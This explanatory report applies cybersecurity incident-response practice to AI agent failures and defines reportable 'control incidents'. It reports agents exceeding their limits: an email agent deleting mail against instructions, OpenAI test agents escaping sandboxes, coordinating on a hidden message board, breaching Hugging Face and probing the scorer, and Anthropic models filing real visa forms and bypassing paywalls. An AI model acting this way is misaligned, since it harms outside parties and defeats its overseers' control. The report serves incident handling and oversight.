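# Incident reporting and organisational learning for AI agent failures, on the model of cybersecurity

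## How cybersecurity handles incidents, and why the method is being applied to AI agents

Incident response is the work an organisation does when something goes wrong with its computer systems. The organisation has to notice the problem, stop it, work out what happened, tell the people affected, repair the damage and change whatever allowed the problem. Computer security specialists have done this since the late 1980s and have standard procedures for it. Since 2025 the US government and AI companies have been adapting those procedures to failures of AI agents, which can delete files, spend money or enter other people's computers even when no attacker is involved.

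An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and software that let it act towards a goal with little supervision. While a chatbot can advise someone on which emails to delete, an agent with access to the mailbox can delete them. The software around the model, called scaffolding, carries out each action the model chooses and feeds the result back to it. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or someone stops it. Larger systems contain several agents and software that divides the work among them. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use. They may be the same company.

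*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a fairly ordinary failure that happened on 23 February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real mailbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test mailbox. The real one was much larger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost while the software was condensing the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails and continued after Yue told it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that controlled it. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it answered that it did and had violated it. That answer is hard to reconcile with the explanation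 that the instruction had been lost, which is a reason to be careful with an agent's own account of what it did.

Such overstepping seems to be common, at least in tests. According to SmarterArticles, an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of several thousand test runs. The rate in everyday use could be quite different.

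Yue needed a stop switch within reach that day and a copy of whatever was lost. A company needs much the same things when an intruder is inside its network, even though nobody had broken into Yue's mailbox.

### The incident cycle, followed through an invented breach

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the standard American guide to handling security incidents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency that writes technical standards, published it in April 2025, and security staff know it by its number, SP 800-61r3. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that breaks security rules. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without permission.

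The previous edition, from 2012, showed incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which led back to preparation. A separate team did this work occasionally. Nelson and colleagues think this was realistic at the time, because incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery can take weeks or months. An organisation that waits until recovery is over to learn from an incident may face the same attack again in the meantime.

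So the 2025 edition has a different layout, based on six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These come from the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general catalogue of what a security programme should achieve. Each function breaks down into coded outcomes. NIST rates every outcome high, medium or low for its importance to incident response, and attaches recommendations to many of them.

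An invented case illustrates the functions. A payroll company pays 30,000 people on behalf of two hundred small firms. An attacker tricks a payroll clerk into revealing her password, then logs in one Saturday night and copies the wage database.

*Govern* covers work the company did, or failed to do, long before that Saturday. The company should have a written incident response policy that defines an incident, explains how to grade severity, and names the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, which matters a good deal when an incident happens at night. It also needs a list of its legal and contractual notification duties, and its supplier contracts should require suppliers to disclose their own incidents.

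Under *identify*, the company keeps inventories of its hardware, software, suppliers and data, including who owns each set of data and where it is stored. Responders use these inventories to work out what an intruder could have reached. The payroll company's inventory includes the wage database but omits a copy that a programmer made in the spring for testing. That copy also holds the records of 11,000 former employees.

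The safeguards under *Protect* are limits on access, staff training, activity logs and backups. Backups are the only safeguard that NIST rates as high priority for incident response, since recovery may depend on them entirely. Our company has good backups, but the clerk's account can open the whole wage database even though she deals with only forty of the client firms.

Nelson and colleagues treat these three functions as part of an organisation's general security work, not as incident response. The functions largely determine how bad an incident will be.

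*Detect* begins with monitoring. At 01:40 on Sunday the company's software raises an alert about a login from a country where it has no staff, followed by a large download. NIST distinguishes events, which are anything observable that involves computing assets, from adverse events, which have negative consequences, and distinguishes both from incidents. Most organisations record far more events than people could read, so software filters them first. Someone then checks the remaining events against written criteria and decides whether to declare an incident. Nobody at the payroll company is on duty when the alert arrives, so an analyst declares the incident at nine o'clock.

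*Respond* is the longest part. A preliminary review confirms that the incident is real and estimates its severity, because a team with limited staff should not take incidents in the order they arrive. NIST suggests setting priorities by factors such as how critical the system is, what data the incident touches and how recoverable the damage is. The team also has to decide whether to cut the attacker off at once or watch for a while to learn more. Nelson and colleagues warn that watching is dangerous, since the attacker may use the time to get further in, and they want the team to discuss it with the legal department first. The payroll company disables the clerk's account (containment), then finds and removes a second account that the attacker had created as a way back in (eradication).

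Meanwhile, the investigators collect logs and record their own actions, protecting both against alteration. They also search beyond the system they already know about. NIST considers a superficial search risky because the incident may continue unnoticed on other machines. In this case, they find that the attacker also took the forgotten test copy, which raises the number of people affected from 30,000 to 41,000.

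The immediate cause is a deceptive email, but NIST asks for the underlying or systemic causes. An investigator who stopped at the email would miss the clerk's excessive access, the untracked copy and the unstaffed weekend shift.

Nelson and colleagues divide the communication that accompanies all this into four kinds. Coordination takes place among the responders, including outside parties such as a cloud provider. Notification means formally telling customers, employees, regulators or others about the incident, often because the law requires it. Public communication includes answering journalists. Information sharing is usually voluntary, as when the payroll company sends details of the deceptive email to its competitors, who may be targeted next.

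To *recover*, staff restore systems and confirm that they work normally. They check the backups for tampering before using them, and they fix the root causes before putting a restored system back into use. The team uses written criteria to decide when recovery is over, then completes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons. Recovery can't undo a theft of data, so the 41,000 sets of bank details remain stolen even after the company rebuilds its server.

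NIST classes *improvement* as a category within identify, but its diagram shows it as a separate layer between preparation and response, with lessons flowing into it from all six functions and back out to them. The payroll company can arrange weekend monitoring of its alerts on Sunday afternoon, without waiting for a final report. Narrowing clerks' access and searching for other stray copies will take longer. A review meeting near the end of recovery lets everyone involved say what worked, and drills and audits can yield lessons without an incident.

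The document leaves out most technical instructions, on the grounds that methods change too often and vary too much between organisations for one static publication to keep up. This makes it easier to apply to AI agents, since little in it depends on a particular kind of computer system. However, somebody else has to work out what counts as containment or evidence when an incident involves an agent.

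### The institutions around the cycle

In most organisations, an incident response team does the core of the work. Its members may be employees, contractors or specialists on call, and they rely on lawyers, press officers, system owners and senior managers for decisions outside their competence. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first well-known incident response team in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled a sizeable part of the early internet.

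Software flaws have their own reporting route. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, so the maker has time to prepare a fix before the details become public. A publicly known flaw can then receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier made up of a year and a number, such as CVE-2021-44228. The identifier lets a software maker and a hospital's IT department be sure they are talking about the same flaw.

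An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects warnings from the companies in one sector, such as banking or electricity, and passes them to the other members. Nelson and colleagues argue for this kind of sharing because the same threats hit many organisations at the same time, and because attackers gain less from developing an attack that everyone can recognise. Only the first argument applies well to AI agents. An agent that oversteps has not invested in developing an attack, but thousands of deployers may be running the same model, so an incident at one can be a useful warning to the rest.

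Organisations share reports more readily when they can control who else sees them. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender marks a document red (for the named recipients only), amber (for the recipients' organisations and, where necessary, their clients), green (for the wider security community) or clear (for anyone).

### How the method came to AI

The official push in the United States came from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2026). The plan says the government should promote AI incident response within existing doctrine and practices, so that a failing AI system does as little harm as possible to critical services (as reproduced in *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon's 2026 slides for a NIST workshop).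 The plan made NIST responsible for working with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into the standards, frameworks and equipment of response teams (American National Standards Institute, 2025). It also called for an ISAC for AI. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed that idea, having earlier urged the government to build a "nervous system" for AI threats.

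More than 400 people took part in NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026. Raunak and Cihon opened it by proposing two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks the AI system, for example by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. They showed the SP 800-61r3 cycle and asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether the resulting incidents were different. NIST planned to update its cybersecurity guidance to address attacks on AI, and to develop new recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

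An agent that breaks into another company does not fit this scheme well, because the break-in is a cybersecurity incident for the victim and a malfunction for the developer. The examples of malfunction on the slides included false statements by models, flattery that feeds users' delusions, and systems that exploit loopholes in their goals, but no break-ins. NIST did hold a panel on who is responsible for what when agents are involved. One panellist came from the AI company Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents would breach that summer.

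By the autumn Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had said that their models, like OpenAI's, had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. When NIST published its account of the workshop, Internal Report 8621, it described the subject as attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction "or unintended actions". The last phrase goes beyond the May categories, probably because of the summer's events. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, the work ahead includes a revision of SP 800-61, new resources for model developers, and a clearer division of responsibilities between developers,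 deployers and users.

The bulletin uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the May workshop used "AI". The US government had come to prefer the new term in the meantime, and official documents from late 2026 use it for the same systems.

The most direct response to the summer was a joint document from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which came out in October marked TLP:CLEAR, deals with control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so breaks limits set by its operator, and with near misses. All of it is voluntary. Its ten practices fall into five stages:

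- Prepare: (1) design and implement technical controls; (2) get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: (3) monitor for unexpected activity; (4) validate and secure the monitors.
- Respond: (5) gather evidence, keep it and analyse it; (6) limit the damage and stop the unwanted activity.
- Recover: (7) check that containment holds, and strengthen it, before agents resume work.
- Report: (8) coordinate with affected parties; (9) notify government; (10) share information publicly.

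The guidance draws openly on SP 800-61r3, and many of its recommendations carry the code of the framework outcome they come from. Its prepare stage combines the framework's govern, identify and protect functions. Reporting, which SP 800-61r3 includes in respond and recover, is a separate stage, while improvement no longer is. Practice 7 requires stronger containment before a restart, which is one kind of learning, but none of the ten headings is about changing the organisation after an incident.

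Cybersecurity is a practical starting point because security teams already handle the harms that NSA (2026) gave as examples of control incidents: unsanctioned network activity, the removal of sensitive data and the compromise of systems. A company that finds an agent in its servers will also run its usual breach procedure, whatever the agent was trying to do.

The organisation running the agent is in a less familiar position. Every example incident that Nelson and colleagues give involves an attacker, and they assume that an organisation has no direct control over its adversaries' methods. But a developer has a good deal of control over its own agent, because it chooses the tools, the network access and the task. Several of the October recommendations use this control. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents only the access a task requires, to build ways of terminating them quickly,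 and to expect agents to frequently find and exploit any weakness in their surroundings.

The agencies also recommend telling agents clearly what the task is and where its limits lie. This recommendation has no framework code beside it, presumably because defenders don't give instructions to intruders. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but Yue had also given her agent a clear limit, and she still had no way to stop it from her phone.

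## One incident from first warning to published report: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI noticed that something was wrong eight days after the break-in began. By then the attack was over and Hugging Face had publicly announced it.

Most of what outsiders know about how the incident unfolded comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, which ends with a table of events timed to the minute. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on transcripts. It concentrates on the week of the attack and does not cover OpenAI's response. The only sources on what OpenAI's staff saw beforehand, and when, are the company's account and some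 press reporting.

### May to 7 July: the early signals

In May OpenAI was training several experimental models. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks as an agent, and the training process rewards it when it succeeds. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant many of the agents to have no contact with the internet or with each other. But they could still fetch software from OpenAI's own servers, which ran a package store called Artifactory, made by JFrog.

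On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent left a file in Artifactory while spending a long time looking for a workaround. Four days later another agent, which lacked a file for its own task, left a note there asking any agent that had the file to upload it. From 13 May more agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

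By 26 May some agents had also reached the open internet. The same day, agents in separate research used other people's accounts to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion, but its agents were evidently misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks earlier.

Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or explain what the team did with this information.

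A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, gained administrator control of Artifactory. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to the ExploitGym run and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until Artifactory crashed under the agents' heavy use late on 4 July.

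The crash got more attention. On 5 July responders opened a security incident and found an unauthorised administrator on Artifactory. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had a rebuilt version running and had told JFrog about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The response was quick and orderly for a compromised server, and it followed much of the sequence in NIST's guide. But the responders treated the server as the problem. Rebuilding it wiped the message board as a side effect, and the agents then resumed work.

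OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, explains that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or see what the communication between agents meant. Yet by OpenAI's own account, its responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in use in May. This information had not reached the people who decided on the restart. The two documents also differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have".

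Press accounts mostly repeat these admissions. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) lists the May observation and the June alert. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. This seems to merge two events, because in OpenAI's account the decision to let a run continue came on 27 June.

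In September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a further passage in which the workers say that no additional security protocols followed. The reporters had seen the messages, and the workers spoke without authorisation.

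These employees were warning about a missing safeguard, not about anything an agent had done. Their complaint fits OpenAI's later admission that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on the tests behind the incident. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

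### 8 to 13 July: the intrusion

On 8 July OpenAI started a new set of ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and others on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The research model did most of what followed. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do.

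That day, agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 were a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched, but once the attack intensified on 11 July, over 90 per cent of those active on the board took part.

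The agents also divided the work among themselves. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and some recipients passed work on to others. A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

The attack itself moved quickly:

- **10 July.** An agent posted working credentials for 14 Hugging Face user accounts on the message board.
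- **11 July.** At 04:38 UTC agents obtained the first confidential data from one of Hugging Face's production servers, including credentials. At 16:07 they ran their own commands on a server for the first time.
- **12 July.** Agents had administrator-level access across several groups of servers, less than 13 hours after they had been running code on only one. They copied private data and collected more credentials, including some for the company's databases and internal messaging.
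- **13 July.** Agents downloaded private source code. They also changed one private code repository, though the change never went into use.

In total they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts belonging to customers of other online services and took over a program that one such customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's own platform was unharmed.

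It is not entirely clear what ended the attack. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping it. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and that the agents had obtained little of use to them. The security team's response and these other factors probably all contributed. OpenAI's responders played no part in ending the attack because they did not yet know about it.

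### 16 to 20 July: two investigations of one incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week beginning 13 July, after its software, which uses AI to sort through security data, flagged a pattern of unusual signals. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It did not yet know which model the agents ran on. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that the company went to the local police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible.

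The investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready beforehand.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from this announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking at the time, and twelve days earlier it had found one of its own servers compromised. But its technical report mentions no check at this point on whether the attackers might be its own agents.

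The agents were still running, and after 13 July they had begun attacking OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. This alert ended the detection delay by leading OpenAI to discover the attack on Hugging Face, although nothing connected the two at the time.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and gained administrator control of a group of research servers. The delay was long enough for these agents to do serious damage, though the same response time might be respectable against a human intruder on a Sunday.

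The connection to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also come across the outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Comparing the two companies' evidence made the link fairly obvious.

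The detection delay is the time from an agent's first unwanted action to the moment the responsible organisation notices it. Here the answer depends a good deal on which action counts as the first:

| Starting point | Days until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|
| First request on the message board, 12 May | 68 |
| First confirmed use of Artifactory to reach the internet, 26 May | 54 |
| Administrator control of Artifactory, 26 June | 23 |
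| Internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | 11 |
| First confidential data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 8 |

Eight days is the fairest figure for how long OpenAI took to detect the intrusion into Hugging Face, and it took a ninth day to learn whose systems its agents had entered. Hugging Face took five days at most. The longer figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. An employee first noticed something very soon after the agents reached the internet in May, but OpenAI took much longer to recognise what its staff had seen.

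### 19 to 29 July: shutting down the agents and locking the models

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on the day it found it. The containment work took longer:

- **19 July.** Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test.
- **20 July.** They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had served as message boards. They blocked ExploitGym from running at all, cut off the sandboxes' outbound network access, and later removed Artifactory from that part of the research environment.
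- **23 July.** Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. They locked the models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.
- **25 July.** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it.
- **29 July.** Staff had found one more version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down.

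The last two steps suggest that the shutdown reported on 23 July was incomplete. A research model can exist in many saved versions, called checkpoints, which several teams may be using. Like the payroll company with its forgotten test copy, OpenAI could secure only the copies it knew about. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

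### 21 July to 26 August: what OpenAI told the public

OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement on 21 July, one day after finding the link. It attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" during an internal evaluation. In an update a week later, OpenAI explained that the second model was a research prototype never meant for release, and disclosed the four accounts on other services. The statement did not mention the message board, the June alert or the incident of 5 July.

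On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date, Fortune (2026) reported. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote that he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The security company Elastic records that Hugging Face published its own technical timeline on 27 July.

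On 5 August, two OpenAI researchers revealed at Black Hat, a large security conference, that the agents had started hacking OpenAI's internal systems during training, as early as May (Gravestein, 2026). Until then, OpenAI had described the incident as something that happened during an evaluation. The software developer Willison (2026) suspected that this difference was the key to what went wrong. Training can reward a model for a behaviour and make it more common, whereas an evaluation measures what the model already does.

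On 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, OpenAI published its technical report and summary, and the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, published their review. The technical report added the observation in late May and the on-call decision of 27 June. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

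### From a security matter to misalignment

OpenAI filed its July statement under "Security" and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Most of the measures it announced concerned software flaws, network controls and help for Hugging Face's defenders, though it also mentioned the need to strengthen the model's alignment. By 22 July, Fortune (2026) was already discussing the incident in terms of misalignment, which means a model behaving in ways its developers or users did not intend.

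By late August OpenAI, too, was attributing the intrusion partly to misaligned behaviour. Its summary lists four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. The technical report acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, an OpenAI page from September, says more directly that the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" but had since come to see it as the work of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

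The new description widened what OpenAI had to investigate. Under the first one, its main task was to find and repair the systems its agents had broken into, which is also how its responders had handled Artifactory on 5 July. If the problem was the models' behaviour, OpenAI also had to find out what else the models had been doing during training and tests. By late September, a wider review had led it to notify dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some cases involved what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's websites that the owners may have to clean up. An agent can do that without breaking into anything, so a search for security breaches alone could easily have missed it.

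## Deciding what counts as a reportable agent incident

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had misused a government website without breaking into it. In a test, Anthropic had the model fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. An official said that nobody had compromised the department's systems.

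The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, described this and Anthropic's other disclosures that week as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the impact of the cases minimal. Both descriptions can be right, because the first is about the model's actions and the second is about their consequences. A definition of "incident" can start from either.

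A reportable incident is one that a law, contract or company policy requires someone to report to a named recipient. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, describes incident reporting as formal notification of a "qualifying" event to a designated authority. Someone therefore has to write down which events qualify. The Super Intelligence Force told companies in October to disclose incidents immediately, but its statement did not define an incident. NIST, the NSA and CISA included a definition in the voluntary guidance they published the following week.

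### What the US definition covers

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits can be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use.

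The guidance does not define "significant". Grammatically, the word applies to the action, not the damage, although the agencies say that severity can depend on both. In some of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude got round limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Claude certainly defeated a control there, but few people would think it warranted an emergency meeting. The agencies leave the threshold to companies and advise them to set criteria for incidents and near misses in advance. This is good advice, because a company that waits until something has happened will be tempted to set the threshold just high enough to exclude it.

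An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. The agencies count an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. They therefore do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

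Instructions from other agents are a less clear case. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents carried out assignments from another agent. They were following instructions in the everyday sense, but those instructions came from neither the operator nor, on a natural reading, an adversary. Their actions should count as uninstructed, because otherwise the definition would exclude much of the incident that most prompted it.

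An instruction can also cover the kind of action but not the target. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security tests in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. The exercise called for hacking, but nobody had told Claude to hack that company. The false briefing, which The Next Web blames, explains only part of this, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The agencies' examples of what a control incident can involve include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error, so an operator's mistake does not exclude a case from the definition.

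Limits can be implicit because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should not do. Curi and Isenstadt (2026) report a borderline example in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*. Many operators would not think to write a rule about paywalls. A workable test is whether the operator would have said no if the agent had asked first. People usually apply this test after the agent has acted, when they may have an interest in the answer, so it is better to write foreseeable limits into the agent's instructions.

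Finally, a control incident does not have to affect anyone outside the organisation. By this definition, OpenAI had one by 26 June at the latest, when its agents took over the company's own Artifactory server.

A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. In aviation or medicine, a near miss is usually an event that almost hurt somebody, whereas here it is one in which an agent almost crossed a significant limit. The visa applications did little harm, but they are an incident rather than a near miss because the model crossed the limit. A company that uses the everyday meaning will misclassify many control incidents as near misses.

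### The agent as source, the system as target

The agencies call an incident a control incident when the AI system is its source, and a cybersecurity incident when a system or some information is its target. An AI system can also be a target, and CISA has run an exercise on such incidents. SecurityWeek quotes the exercise's definition, which applies the usual cybersecurity test to the AI system, to systems it enables or creates, and to the information stored on any of them. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at NIST's May workshop, also lists the role of deceiver, as when an attacker uses AI to write more convincing fraudulent emails. Such an attack isn't a control incident, because the AI does what its user wants.

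The attack on Hugging Face was both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident. Stealing a model's weights is only a cybersecurity incident. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment from an account it is allowed to use, that is normally only a control incident. The agencies' other examples outside computer security include agents operating physical machinery or contacting outsiders without permission.

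The two categories can overlap, because the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of law and of acceptable use policies. A website's terms of use probably forbid false visa applications, so on a broad reading the State Department had a cybersecurity incident even though nobody hacked it. Hoefer reads the case more narrowly, as something very like the control incident that the guidance describes rather than a conventional intrusion. His reading is more useful for deciding what to do next, because the fault was in the model's behaviour, not the department's servers.

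The statutory definition also includes imminent threats, so an imminent data leak from a computer counts as a cybersecurity incident, whereas an agent that is about to cross a limit counts only as a near miss. Someone who moves between the two procedures may easily confuse their categories.

### Definitions that start from harm

Most other definitions ask first what damage an AI system did. The best known comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, build a reporting form on it. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

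- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The form has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, which Perset and colleagues selected from 88 in existing databases and frameworks. They want anyone to be able to submit a report, and the definition suits that aim because an injured person knows about the injury but usually doesn't know what the operator told the system to do.

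The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has proposed standard contents for an incident report, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that CSET's proposal builds on the OECD definition but also uses "AI incident" for near misses. None of the five headings specifically covers the agent's instructions or limits, so a company that uses CSET's list for agents should add both.

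Harm-based definitions cover many incidents that the US definition misses. A recruitment system that ranks women lower because of patterns in its training data may be working exactly as its operator set it up. Nobody has lost control of the system, but the applicants have still suffered discrimination. The same is true of a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, and of most deliberate misuse.

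On the other hand, they are hard to apply to agents that cross limits without doing much damage. The visa applications don't fit neatly into any of the OECD's four harms, though they might count as a hazard, depending on how broadly one reads "plausibly". The Hugging Face attack may qualify because the agents downloaded private source code, which is intellectual property, but that is an odd basis for classifying such a large break-in. The thresholds in current laws are higher still. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no agent breakout has clearly met those set by state law in California, New York or Illinois.

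A company that runs agents needs to check every event against both definitions and record both results, because the definitions serve different purposes. The control definition suits a developer who wants to know whether its safeguards work, and the harm definition suits a regulator or an injured customer.

### Five questions, in order

1. **Was the action instructed?** Search the operator's instructions, and everything the agent read, for a direction to do what it did. If an outsider planted one, treat the event as a cybersecurity incident. If the operator gave one, the operator's decision is what needs examining. If there was none, the event may be a control incident.
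2. **Which limit did the agent cross?** Write the limit down and note whether anyone had stated it beforehand. If the agent crossed none, it may simply have done its job badly. If it tried and failed, consider a near miss.
3. **Who was affected?** This settles most duties to notify, and the answer can make an event reportable whatever the first two answers were.
4. **Could it have gone further?** Record what stopped it, and whether that was a safeguard or luck.
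5. **Has it happened before?** Search for the same behaviour, not the same damage.

The visa case is a control incident and a recurring one. Anthropic had told the model to use a practice form, so the model crossed at least an implicit limit when it used the live site. The applications affected the State Department and could perhaps have gone further. There is no report of an Anthropic safeguard catching the first application in May before the 19 in August. In July a model also sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, which is similar behaviour with a potentially worse result.

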